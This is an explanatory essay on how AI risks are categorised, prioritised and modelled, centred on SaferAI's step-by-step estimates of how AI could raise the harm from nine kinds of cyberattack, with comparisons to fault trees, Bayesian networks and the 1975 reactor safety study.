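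The 18% figure is correct only if the ten scenarios are independent. If they all required the same rare event, such as the theft of one particular AI model, they might happen together or not at all, and the chance for the whole heading could be as low as 2%. If no two could happen together, it would be 20%. An expert who rates a broad heading has to guess how its scenarios are related, probably without noticing.

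Which of the two catalogues is more useful depends on whether the scenarios share a defence. If a single safeguard halved the chance of all ten, the figure for the heading would fall from 18% to just under 10%, a larger reduction than the five points from eliminating the rival. But if every scenario needed its own defence, eliminating one of the ten would reduce the 18% by less than two points, so eliminating the rival would do more. It therefore makes sense to group scenarios that one measure could stop and to separate those that share only a name.

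The category "weapons and cyberattacks" does poorly by this standard. Saeri and colleagues note that it ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. A filter that keeps a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen would not stop an army's drones or the ransom gang in SaferAI's model. A few measures, such as preventing the theft of the most capable models, apply to much of the category, but they can't help when the attacker built the model.

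The way categories are divided can change which one ranks first. In the vote on top concerns, disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality, a closely related category, got 21.6%. If the two had been one category and the same experts had chosen it, its share would have been between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many people picked both. It would have beaten the 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks unless nearly four in five of those who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. Splitting weapons and cyberattacks into separate categories could only have helped the merged category win.

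Saeri and colleagues knew that their headings were coarse, but kept them because finer ones would have made the survey unmanageable. The panel already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios, and judge seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors for each. That is a good reason, and they suggest breaking up the highest-priority risks in later work. Until someone does so, the order of the list depends partly on how the repository's coders divided the risks.

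### Total risk and reducible risk

Even a perfect ranking by severity wouldn't show where to spend money. Suppose category A causes 1,000 deaths in an average year and category B causes 200. Governments already spend heavily on A, so the next $1 million would prevent only 0.1% of its deaths, or one a year. Hardly anyone has worked on B, and $1 million would pay for a simple check that prevents 5% of its deaths, or ten a year.

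| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reduction from the next $1 million | 0.1% | 5% |
| Deaths prevented per year | 1 | 10 |

Category A is five times as harmful as category B, but the next million does ten times as much good if spent on B. Spending it on A would be better only if it reduced A's harm by more than 1%. B's advantage wouldn't last forever, since the cheap options run out and later millions would achieve less.

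Saeri and colleagues cite a risk management standard under which organisations should allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. In this example, following that rule would put five-sixths of the money into A. The rule is tolerable for someone who knows nothing about what the money would achieve, because a 1% reduction in a bigger problem prevents more harm, but it becomes a poor one as soon as better information is available.

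The study's two scenarios might provide that information. The chance of catastrophe fell by about ten points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for AI systems that pursue their own goals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online display of the results, lets readers compare the risks by how much mitigations reduce their average severity. This comparison is closer to what a funder needs than the main ranking is.

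These improvements don't show how tractable each risk is, which Saeri and colleagues say they did not study. The reductions in average severity were all between 0.36 and 0.53 points, which leaves little room to tell the risks apart. Saeri and colleagues also give three possible reasons why the worst risks improved most. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun, or the risks may have had further to fall. The results don't show which of these explanations apply. The study also didn't estimate what the mitigations would cost, and each expert was free to imagine different ones, so a nine-point improvement can't guide a budget.

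Total risk is the better guide for deciding whether to go ahead with something at all. Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to reduce might justify restricting the use of AI systems or pausing their development. For that decision, the 12% that remains for weapons and cyberattacks matters more than the nine points that mitigations might remove.

A funder also has to choose specific projects within a category. Money for "weapons and cyberattacks" might go to companies that check orders for synthetic DNA, or to faster software fixes for small firms. One could be a hundred times as valuable as the other, but both would appear under the same heading with the same 21.0%.

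### Finding neglected subjects

Broad headings are better suited to catching omissions, in laws as well as in safety plans. The best example so far is the mapping of governance documents that MIT and CSET published in April 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* takes its documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI, as it stood on 23 March 2026.

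A language model read each document and judged how well it covered each of the 24 subdomains. CSET and the MIT team had chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a pilot on about 950 documents after comparing five models with six human reviewers. That comparison used only six documents, and a fuller check was unfinished when the map appeared, so the results are useful for broad patterns but not for exact counts.

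According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, these are the extremes:

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks (harm from AI systems interacting) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralisation |
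| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Governance failure probably doesn't belong in the left-hand column. In an earlier version of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the language model had applied this heading incorrectly and that nobody should rely on the result. The model still gives too much credit to documents that use the language of governance, as nearly any law does.

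The heading on security vulnerabilities, which is also easy to misread, covers attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing customers' details. Attacks that criminals carry out using AI come under weapons and cyberattacks, a category that is in neither column.

In the Delphi results, power centralisation came fourth for severity and second in the vote on top concerns. Environmental harm was one of the five risks that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Both are in the right-hand column, among the subjects that lawmakers write about least.

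The MIT team suggests that some topics are neglected because they are newer or fit less easily into existing legal concepts. Privacy law is decades old, whereas few legislators have had to think about large numbers of AI systems dealing with each other. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an online essay, argues that companies' own policies have a similar gap because they handle the risks that could get in the way of a company's growth and ignore those to which the company itself contributes, such as market concentration and lost jobs. This is plausible for company policies, but it can't fully explain the neglect in AGORA, which consists mostly of government documents.

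A count of documents is also a rough measure of what governments have done. Most of the archive is American. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43% of the documents classed as binding law had been enacted, while 46% were defunct and the rest were still proposals. A risk could therefore look well covered because of many bills that failed.

AGORA can also understate how much existing law covers a risk, because it is meant to include only documents that deal directly with AI. A competition authority could break up an AI monopoly, and an environmental agency could limit a data centre's water use, under general laws that never mention AI and so don't appear in the archive. Before proposing a new law on power centralisation, a legislator would need to check what competition law already allows.

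## Turning a category into specified scenarios

A broad heading such as "weapons and cyberattacks" covers more scenarios than anyone could describe in detail, so breaking it up means choosing which to leave out. SaferAI, whose model of a ransom gang appeared earlier, has published its procedure for cyberattacks. Its researchers listed actors, targets and methods, combined them, discarded nearly all the combinations, and wrote out the remaining attacks step by step.

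### From 560 combinations to nine

Murray, Barrett and colleagues used existing lists wherever they could, so that others could repeat the exercise. They classified actors on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). They took targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors, such as healthcare and energy. Their attack types came from an earlier study of real incidents, which identified seven types, including phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files).

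These lists give 560 combinations, apparently from five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors on the American list and the seven attack types (5 × 16 × 7). The total depends heavily on how finely someone divides the lists. Murray, Quarks and colleagues, who applied the method, sorted the sectors into four groups, which would give only 140 combinations.

The researchers also had to revise the list of attack types, because it included phishing, which is usually just one step in an attack. With help from cybersecurity specialists, they wrote fuller descriptions, such as breaking in through a software flaw and then extorting the victim. They didn't give the attacker's intent or the target's defences separate headings, because both largely follow from the other choices.

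Four principles then reduced the list:

- Historical prevalence: prefer attacks that have been common.
- Realism: drop combinations that the attacker couldn't manage, such as a hobbyist sabotaging a power grid.
- Expected uplift: keep only attacks where AI should noticeably improve the chance of success, the number of attacks or the range of targets within reach.
- Removal of duplicates: drop scenarios that closely resemble another.

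After several rounds of discussion with four specialists, nine scenarios remained:

| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Businesses and institutions with money or valuable data | Fraudulent emails that impersonate a trusted person |
| OC2 | The same | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data and extorting the owner |
| OC2 | The same | Phishing and software that steals login details, to gain access for sale to other criminals |
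| OC3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| OC3 | A small firm | Breaking in through a software flaw, then copying and locking files |
| OC3 | A large firm | The same |
| OC4 | A small infrastructure facility | Moving from office computers to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| OC4 | A large infrastructure facility | The same |
| OC5 | Government, defence or communications | Stealing secrets with software that changes form to avoid detection |

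Murray, Quarks and colleagues included the two pairs of scenarios that differ only in the size of the target to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

None of the nine scenarios covers transport or the emergency services, although these made up one of the four target groups. The preference for attacks that have been common also makes new ones easier to miss. Specialists told Murray, Barrett and colleagues that AI might produce entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. The researchers accepted this bias because they were looking only 12 months ahead. They published in December 2025, so that period is nearly over and the list is due for review.

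Under the expected uplift rule, researchers keep only the attacks they expect AI to help with, so finding that AI helps with most of them would be weak evidence that it helps with cyberattacks in general. The rule is still a sensible way to decide which attacks to study first.

### Writing out the steps

According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario names the source of danger and the conditions it needs, lists the events in causal order, marks where a defence could succeed or fail, and ends with a specific harm. SaferAI takes the order of events from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' behaviour from the research organisation MITRE. The catalogue contains 14 general aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it, and many specific techniques for each.

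Of the 14 aims, Murray, Quarks and colleagues keep only those where failure would end the attack. They also try not to count the same failure twice. An attacker who can't find a victim never starts, so that failure reduces the number of attempts, not the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the estimate for "getting in" already accounts for avoiding alarms, adding a separate step for that would make the attack look harder than it is.

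They split an aim into techniques only if the techniques are essential and AI would affect them differently. They keep a step whole if the attacker is a state, since outsiders rarely know how states operate, or if the step nearly always succeeds.

The steps can then combine in three ways. Sometimes an attacker must succeed at all of them, such as getting into a system and running harmful software on it. Sometimes one of several is enough, and the attacker can try them all. In other cases the attacker has to pick one, because trying a second might expose the operation. If two ways in have independent 30% and 40% chances of working, an attacker who can try both has a 58% chance of getting in (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), while one who must choose has at most a 40% chance.

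The last task is to mark the bottlenecks. Suppose an attack has three necessary steps, two with a 90% chance of success and one with a 10% chance. The whole attack works about 8% of the time. If AI raises the hard step's chance to 20%, the attack's chance of success doubles to about 16%. If AI instead makes both easy steps certain, the attack's chance of success rises only to 10%.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues use this logic to save their experts' time, and don't ask for an uplift estimate on any step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time. Skipping a single step seems harmless, since even perfect help with it could increase the attacker's overall success by at most 18%. Skipping several is riskier, because four steps at 85% all succeed only 52% of the time. Perfect help with all four would nearly double the attacker's overall success, and the model would leave out that increase.

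### Trees and networks

Analysts have several standard ways to draw these pathways. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. For the small firm facing a ransom gang, it might look like this:

- The firm loses the use of its files. This requires all of the following:
  - The gang gets into the network, by any one of these routes:
    - a software flaw
    - a tricked employee
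    - a stolen password
  - The gang locks the files.
  - The firm has no working backup.

Engineers look for the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the harm, which they call minimal cut sets. This tree has three, one for each way in, and all three include the missing backup. So reliable backups would block every route in the tree, while faster software fixes would block only one. But the gang in SaferAI's model also copies the files and threatens to publish them. Backups don't help with that, so that threat needs a separate tree.

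An event tree traces what could follow from a first event. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases, without enough safeguards, a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The outcome depends on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences catch those attacks, and, if they don't, whether an attack reaches critical infrastructure. With invented chances of 50% that somebody adapts the model, 20% that the defences then fail and 10% that an attack then reaches infrastructure, the worst outcome has a 1% chance. The other outcomes are that nobody adapts the model (50%), that defences stop the attacks (40%), and that an attack succeeds but does less damage (9%).

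Analysts often use fault trees and event trees together, sometimes in one "bow-tie" diagram with the causes of a central event on the left and its consequences on the right. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) also recommends working in both directions. Starting from an AI ability can reveal harms that nobody has listed, and starting from a known harm keeps the analysis focused on outcomes that matter.

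An attack tree is close to a fault tree with the attacker's goal at the top. Murray, Quarks and colleagues considered drawing one for a typical company network but decided against it because no single network could represent all the others, there was little data on specific set-ups, and experts would have had to estimate far too many numbers.

Trees are worse at handling causes that affect several steps at once. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed 90% of the time at each of two steps, while the other half succeed only 10% of the time. Each step then works in 50% of attempts. Overall, 41% of attacks succeed, but multiplying the two step averages gives only 25%. The product is too low because most gangs that complete the first step are skilled, and so are likely to complete the second.

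A Bayesian network can represent this as a diagram of boxes joined by arrows, where the probabilities in each box depend on the boxes that point to it. Here, one box for the gang's skill would have arrows to both steps. Analysts can also update the whole network when new evidence arrives, such as a test result or an incident report.

SaferAI uses simple Bayesian networks. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones worked. That can solve the problem in this example, because the right estimate for the second step is 82%, and 50% × 82% = 41%. The networks omit other connections. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but their model treats the number of attackers and the chance of success as unrelated. If AI increases both, the model may underestimate the harm.

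### Why more labels are not enough

Drawing pathways takes a lot of work, so it is tempting to make a category more precise by attaching more labels to it. Chin does both for six catastrophic risks, which makes it possible to compare the results. He first sets out the hazard, event and consequence for each, including the two misuse risks described earlier:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
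|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A model with CBRN abilities | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model with hacking abilities | A cyberattack | Damaged infrastructure, broken supply chains or international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human workers | People lose their autonomy |
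| Environmental risk | Energy-hungry data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | An unstable international situation | Almost any trigger | War |

Chin then labels each risk on seven dimensions. These are the results for the two misuse risks:

| Dimension | What it asks | CBRN | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Intentional | Intentional |
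| Competency | Does the harm come from AI working well or from AI failing? | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Who acts, people or AI? | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Is one AI system involved, or several interacting? | Single agent | Single agent |
| Linearity | Is there a direct chain of causes, or are there feedback loops? | Linear | Linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spread to others? | Internalised | Internalised |
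| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | First-order | First-order |

The biological and cyberattack risks differ on only one dimension, because AI systems could in theory carry out a cyberattack without human involvement. Yet their pathways have little in common. In Chin's biological example, someone uses an AI design tool to help design, produce and release a harmful agent, which requires physical work. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, and the harm depends on what the attacker hits.

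Chin's historical examples show the same contrast. The person behind the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 had sophisticated laboratory equipment and specialist skills. Stuxnet, a computer program discovered in 2010, reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Laboratory controls might have stopped the first attack but could not have stopped the second.

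The labels are useful because Chin links each one to safeguards that suit any risk with that label. Both risks involve deliberate misuse, so a developer could respond to both by checking customers' identities and looking for suspicious use. But somebody has to follow each risk's pathway to find measures that work for only one of them, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing software faster.

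Some labels are also debatable. Calling the reach of CBRN risks "internalised" seems odd, since most victims of an epidemic would have no connection to the AI system or the attack. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each of his pathways shows only one scenario among many. Adding an eighth or ninth dimension wouldn't change this, because a defender often needs details specific to one scenario, and a label describes only what a group of scenarios has in common.

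### How small the steps should be

Analysts who write out a pathway have to decide how finely to divide it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give good reasons for small steps. An expert estimating the chance that a gang extorts a firm must consider dozens of things at once, but can think quite clearly about whether the gang could write one piece of software. Small steps also match the narrow abilities that AI tests usually measure.

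Small steps are also easier to check. In one experiment, the team secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities in a model, and the reasons given for them, then sent it to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, and he might have missed a subtler change, but it is hard to imagine a similar test for a single overall estimate of yearly harm.

The main drawback of specifying scenarios is that they can miss routes. Suppose an expert thinks a state has an 80% chance of getting into a certain network. An analyst splits this into two routes, a software flaw with a 50% chance of working and a tricked employee with a 40% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is only 70%. The expert may have been allowing for a bribed insider, or for a route nobody involved could have named. Modellers can add a "leak" term to cover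 unlisted routes, but SaferAI set it to zero to keep its first models simple.

Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps. One might picture a patient intruder who is very unlikely to be noticed, and another a fast one who finishes in an hour. Combining the first expert's figure for stealth with the second's for speed produces an estimate for an attack that neither had in mind.

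Small errors also compound. The ransom gang's attack has eleven steps, and if experts set each step's chance of success 10% too low, their estimate of the overall chance is less than a third of the true value (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). The errors would partly cancel out if some estimates were too high and others too low, but not if caution led the experts to underestimate every step.

Small steps also take a lot of expert time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that completing one model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the subject. They keep dividing until an expert can estimate each step and each way that AI might help appears separately in the model. They stop earlier if there are good records of how often a stage succeeds but not of how attackers manage it. This seems right, since dividing such a stage would replace a measurement with several guesses. Where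 experts have time, it would help to ask them for the overall figure separately. A large gap between that figure and the product of the step estimates would suggest a missing route or a misunderstood question.

Wisakanto and colleagues offer a much coarser method. One simplified version has only three factors:

chance of harm = chance that the AI ability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance that the misuse causes harm

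If the three chances are 50%, 10% and 2%, their product is 0.1%. Assessors don't have to be this precise, because they only place each scenario in one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood. The top likelihood band covers chances from 10% to 50%. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer to cover many dangers roughly because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

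They also offer a way to search for scenarios that doesn't depend on past attacks. Assessors take one feature of an AI system at a time, such as its planning ability or its knowledge of biology, imagine it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. This could fill some of the gaps left by SaferAI's preference for common attacks.

The three-factor formula suits rare disasters better than everyday crime. Thousands of ransom attacks happen every year, so the chance of at least one is practically 100%, and firms and governments would want to know how many to expect. The formula also has no baseline, so it counts harm that would have happened without AI. Because the middle factor covers every possible attacker, it can't show whether a safeguard should stop a lone amateur or a state.

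The method's summary can also understate risk because it keeps only the highest risk rating for each group of related features. For the ten independent 2% scenarios in the earlier example, it would show the rating of only one, although their combined chance belongs in the top likelihood band. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest rating so that averaging can't hide a serious danger, and they provide a separate table that counts all the scenarios.

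### The reactor study of 1975

Nuclear engineers had to make similar choices. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the chance and consequences of a major reactor accident.

Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that earlier estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident had been wildly inconsistent. In the 1960s one group of consultants concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Another estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year of operation. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

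Rasmussen's team used fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed for the American missile programme in 1962. The work took three years, cost $3 million and employed nearly 60 experts. The report, WASH-1400, appeared in 1975, by which time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the regulation of reactors. Critics attacked the report's calculations, incomplete data and comparisons with other risks. Officials had wanted to persuade the public that reactors were safe. According to the NRC's short official history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the executive summary presented very low probabilities with far more confidence than the data justified. An outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In January 1979 the NRC disowned the summary.

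Two months later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) called it the worst accident in the history of commercial nuclear power. It began with a small loss of cooling water, which the operators' mistakes made much worse. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown when safety planning concentrated on large, sudden failures.

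Three Mile Island showed that the team had found an important pathway that others had neglected, even though many of its numbers were poor. One accident can't show that a probability was right. Official inquiries then called for more work of this kind, and regulators gradually took it up again. The NRC now uses probabilities alongside engineers' qualitative judgement. For AI, this history supports writing out pathways more than it supports trusting the overall probability calculated from them.

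The analogy with reactors is weak. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps, valves and pipes separately and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can take a modern AI model apart like this, and that its behaviour may change with further training or a new release. These problems matter most for accidents and loss of control. In a misuse scenario, the attacker carries out many of the steps, and analysts can study a ransom gang's methods without knowing how a language model works inside.

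Attackers create a different difficulty because they learn. Touzet and colleagues note that someone whose first 100 phishing messages fail will write the next one differently, so records of past failures predict less than they would for a machine part such as a valve. AI also changes within months, while a reactor design stays in use for decades, so a model of AI misuse can be out of date soon after the experts finish it.

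The comparison is stronger on the political side. The Atomic Energy Commission had a stake in the industry it was assessing and wanted a low estimate of the risk. An AI company that estimates the danger of its own product is in much the same position, which is a good reason for it to publish the steps and ranges behind its estimate, not just a reassuring summary.

### Which details each user needs

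Murray, Quarks and colleagues wrote their models for defenders, evaluators, AI companies and policymakers, few of whom need every detail. A firm protecting its own network can ignore the number of gangs worldwide, and a legislator can usually ignore the order in which a gang uses its tools. But the legislator would need numbers to set a legal limit on harm, because nobody could derive one from a category name or a test score. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

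| User | Typical decision | Details that matter most | Details that can stay rough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Which abilities to test, and on whom | The attacker's existing skill, the bottlenecks, and the AI ability that each one calls for | The number of attackers and the total yearly harm |
| Company deciding on release | Whether the safeguards are good enough | The whole pathway, the baseline (including models already available), the uplift, and the size of harm with its range | Differences between scenarios that the same safeguard would stop |
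| Legislator | Which dangers a law should cover, and who must act | The kinds of actor and harm, who is able to interrupt the pathway, and what existing law covers | The attacker's individual technical steps |
| Defender | What to fix first | Likely attackers, the methods they use on similar targets, and how many routes each defence would block | Worldwide totals and which AI model the attacker used |

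## Cyberattacks: nine scenarios behind one heading

SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios differ in how much AI helps the attacker and in how it helps. AI might draw in new criminals, let existing gangs attack more often, raise their chance of success or make each successful attack more damaging. Defenders would respond differently to each of these changes, so Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimated them separately.

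### A worked example

They use the same formula as for the ransom gang, with the chance of success divided into steps:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 gangs each attack four firms a year. An attack succeeds only if all three of its steps work, and each successful attack costs the victim $1 million. AI brings in ten more gangs, lets every gang make one extra attack a year, and helps with two of the three steps.

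| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Chance that step A works | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance that step B works | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Chance that step C works | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Chance that all three work | 12% | 21.6% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Yearly harm | $24 million | $64.8 million | 2.7 |

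The harm in the table is 2.7 times as high, although no other figure doubles. The total number of attempts rises from 200 to 300, a factor of 1.5, and the better chance of success contributes a factor of 1.8 (1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7).

The increase in dollars is harder to divide. More attempts alone would add $12 million, and a better chance of success alone would add $19.2 million. Together they add $40.8 million, because the extra attempts also succeed more often, and there is no obvious way to divide the remaining $9.6 million. Murray, Quarks and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Measured this way, the extra gangs account for about 18% of the uplift in this example, the extra attempts for 22% and the better chance of success for 59%.

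The breakdown can also be used to estimate how much harm a safeguard would prevent. If a developer stopped its AI from helping with step B, the chance of success would fall to 14.4% and yearly harm to $43.2 million, eliminating more than half of the harm that AI added. Blocking help with step C wouldn't reduce the harm, because AI wasn't helping with that step.

### Where SaferAI's numbers came from

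Nobody has measured how much AI changes each factor for a real gang, so Murray, Quarks and colleagues looked for public tests whose scores could serve as indicators. They chose two from more than 20. Cybench contains 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

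The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, the extortion of a small firm. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters and answered again. In each round, each person had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability.

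Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts also made estimates for the small-firm scenario so that these could be compared with the human estimates.

The study compares three levels of AI: no useful AI, the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical model that solves every task in two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The best scores in October 2025 were 55% and 12.5% respectively. Murray, Quarks and colleagues assumed that attackers could use all of a model's abilities, with no working safeguards, and that defenders would carry on as before. They call the results illustrative and warn against reading them as a forecast.

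### Results for the nine scenarios

Estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, and the estimates were significantly higher still with the hypothetical model.

The largest proportional rise in the study was for amateurs who commit fraud by email. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already help an amateur personalise messages and collect information about victims. This is plausible, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their tests measures skill at deceiving people. This rise is therefore based on scores for a different skill, and probably comes mostly from the simulated experts' general reasoning.

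The uplift had no clear relationship to the attacker's skill, so there was little evidence that AI mainly helps amateurs or mainly helps states. The number of attackers contributed most to the uplift in some scenarios, and the chance of success or the damage per attack did in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a shortage of infrastructure to limit it.

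The two ransomware scenarios have the same kind of gang but different victims. For small firms, the estimated number of attackers and the number of successful attacks both rose with better AI. For large firms, the number of attackers hardly changed and successes rose only modestly. An insurer that had read only "AI increases ransomware" might raise every customer's premium by the same percentage, while these estimates suggest that small firms face most of the increase. (Part of the difference may come from who answered, since the humans estimated only the small-firm scenario.)

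The results for infrastructure were less clear. More attackers turned to large facilities as AI improved, but successful attacks rose less there than at small ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues conclude that they would need more direct modelling to tell whether AI lets attackers attack larger targets.

### Everyday crime and rare disasters

Average yearly harm can also be the same for frequent small crimes and a rare disaster. A hundred thousand $10,000 frauds a year cost $1 billion. A 10% yearly chance of a $10 billion blackout has the same average, but a government would prepare for it differently. Murray, Quarks and colleagues concede that their method handles extreme outcomes poorly, and that some decision-makers would rather know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

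Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, have modelled some of the extreme cases separately. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to cut off around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. An AI model could therefore make small attacks on electricity companies much easier without bringing attackers close to causing a national catastrophe.

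Ordinary crime creates the opposite problem. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that companies' safety policies usually focus on single events that do enormous damage, whereas cybercrime does its damage through many separate incidents. A company that looked only for one huge attack could overlook amateur fraud, which had the largest proportional rise in SaferAI's study.

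### Problems with the simulated experts

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger, in places more than ten times as large.

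The humans may have been wrong. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. But eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts, so a possible tenfold error makes their totals nearly useless for setting a limit on harm. The ranking of the scenarios might still hold if the simulated experts' estimates were too low by the same proportion everywhere, but that can't be checked with only one scenario to compare.

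AI seemed to reduce harm in two scenarios, espionage by a top-level state and extortion of a large firm, but these results are also suspicious. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of 2025 would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That could happen for a while, but a competent intelligence service would presumably stop using a tool that made its work worse.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues give a second explanation, which is statistical. For quantities, they calculate the average from a range:

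average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline runs from 0 to 100, with 10 as the most likely value. The average is about 23, because the small chance of very high values pulls it up. A simulated expert then decides that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 20. The average falls by almost half, to about 12, even though the expert thinks AI makes things worse.

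The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the baseline in these scenarios, so the two falls may be artefacts of the method. The same effect lowered some individual factors in the other scenarios, where increases in other factors outweighed it. The uplift estimates for some of the seven remaining scenarios may therefore also be too low.

### Measuring what AI makes cheaper

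Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the money, time or skill needed for the hard steps of an attack. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for instance, can take an expert months. If AI did much of that work, more groups could carry out attacks that only rich organisations could mount before.

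Their method is to choose a set of typical attacks, find the expensive steps in each, test AI models on those steps, and combine the results into a score for how much cheaper the attacks become. They compare this to how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. Repeating this with each new model would show which attacks are getting cheaper and how quickly.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose the seven types of attack that later became SaferAI's starting point by drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of real break-ins. They found the expensive steps by combining those records with specialists' estimates of the relative cost of each stage in past attacks.

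AI can make attacks more frequent by lowering their cost, and an estimate of their chance of success would miss this. If an attack costs $50,000, of which $40,000 goes on one step that never fails, and AI cuts the cost of that step to $4,000, the chance of success stays the same. But a gang with $200,000 a year can now afford 14 attacks instead of four. SaferAI's formula can include this effect under attempts per actor, but an expert would have to work it out without help from the model. Looking only at costs can also mislead, because a step that costs almost nothing but usually fails may look unimportant in a list of expenses even though it stops most attacks.

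For their first test, Rodriguez and colleagues gave an early 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11 of them, including both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The results by type of skill were:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
| Writing malicious software | 30% |
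| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 6% |

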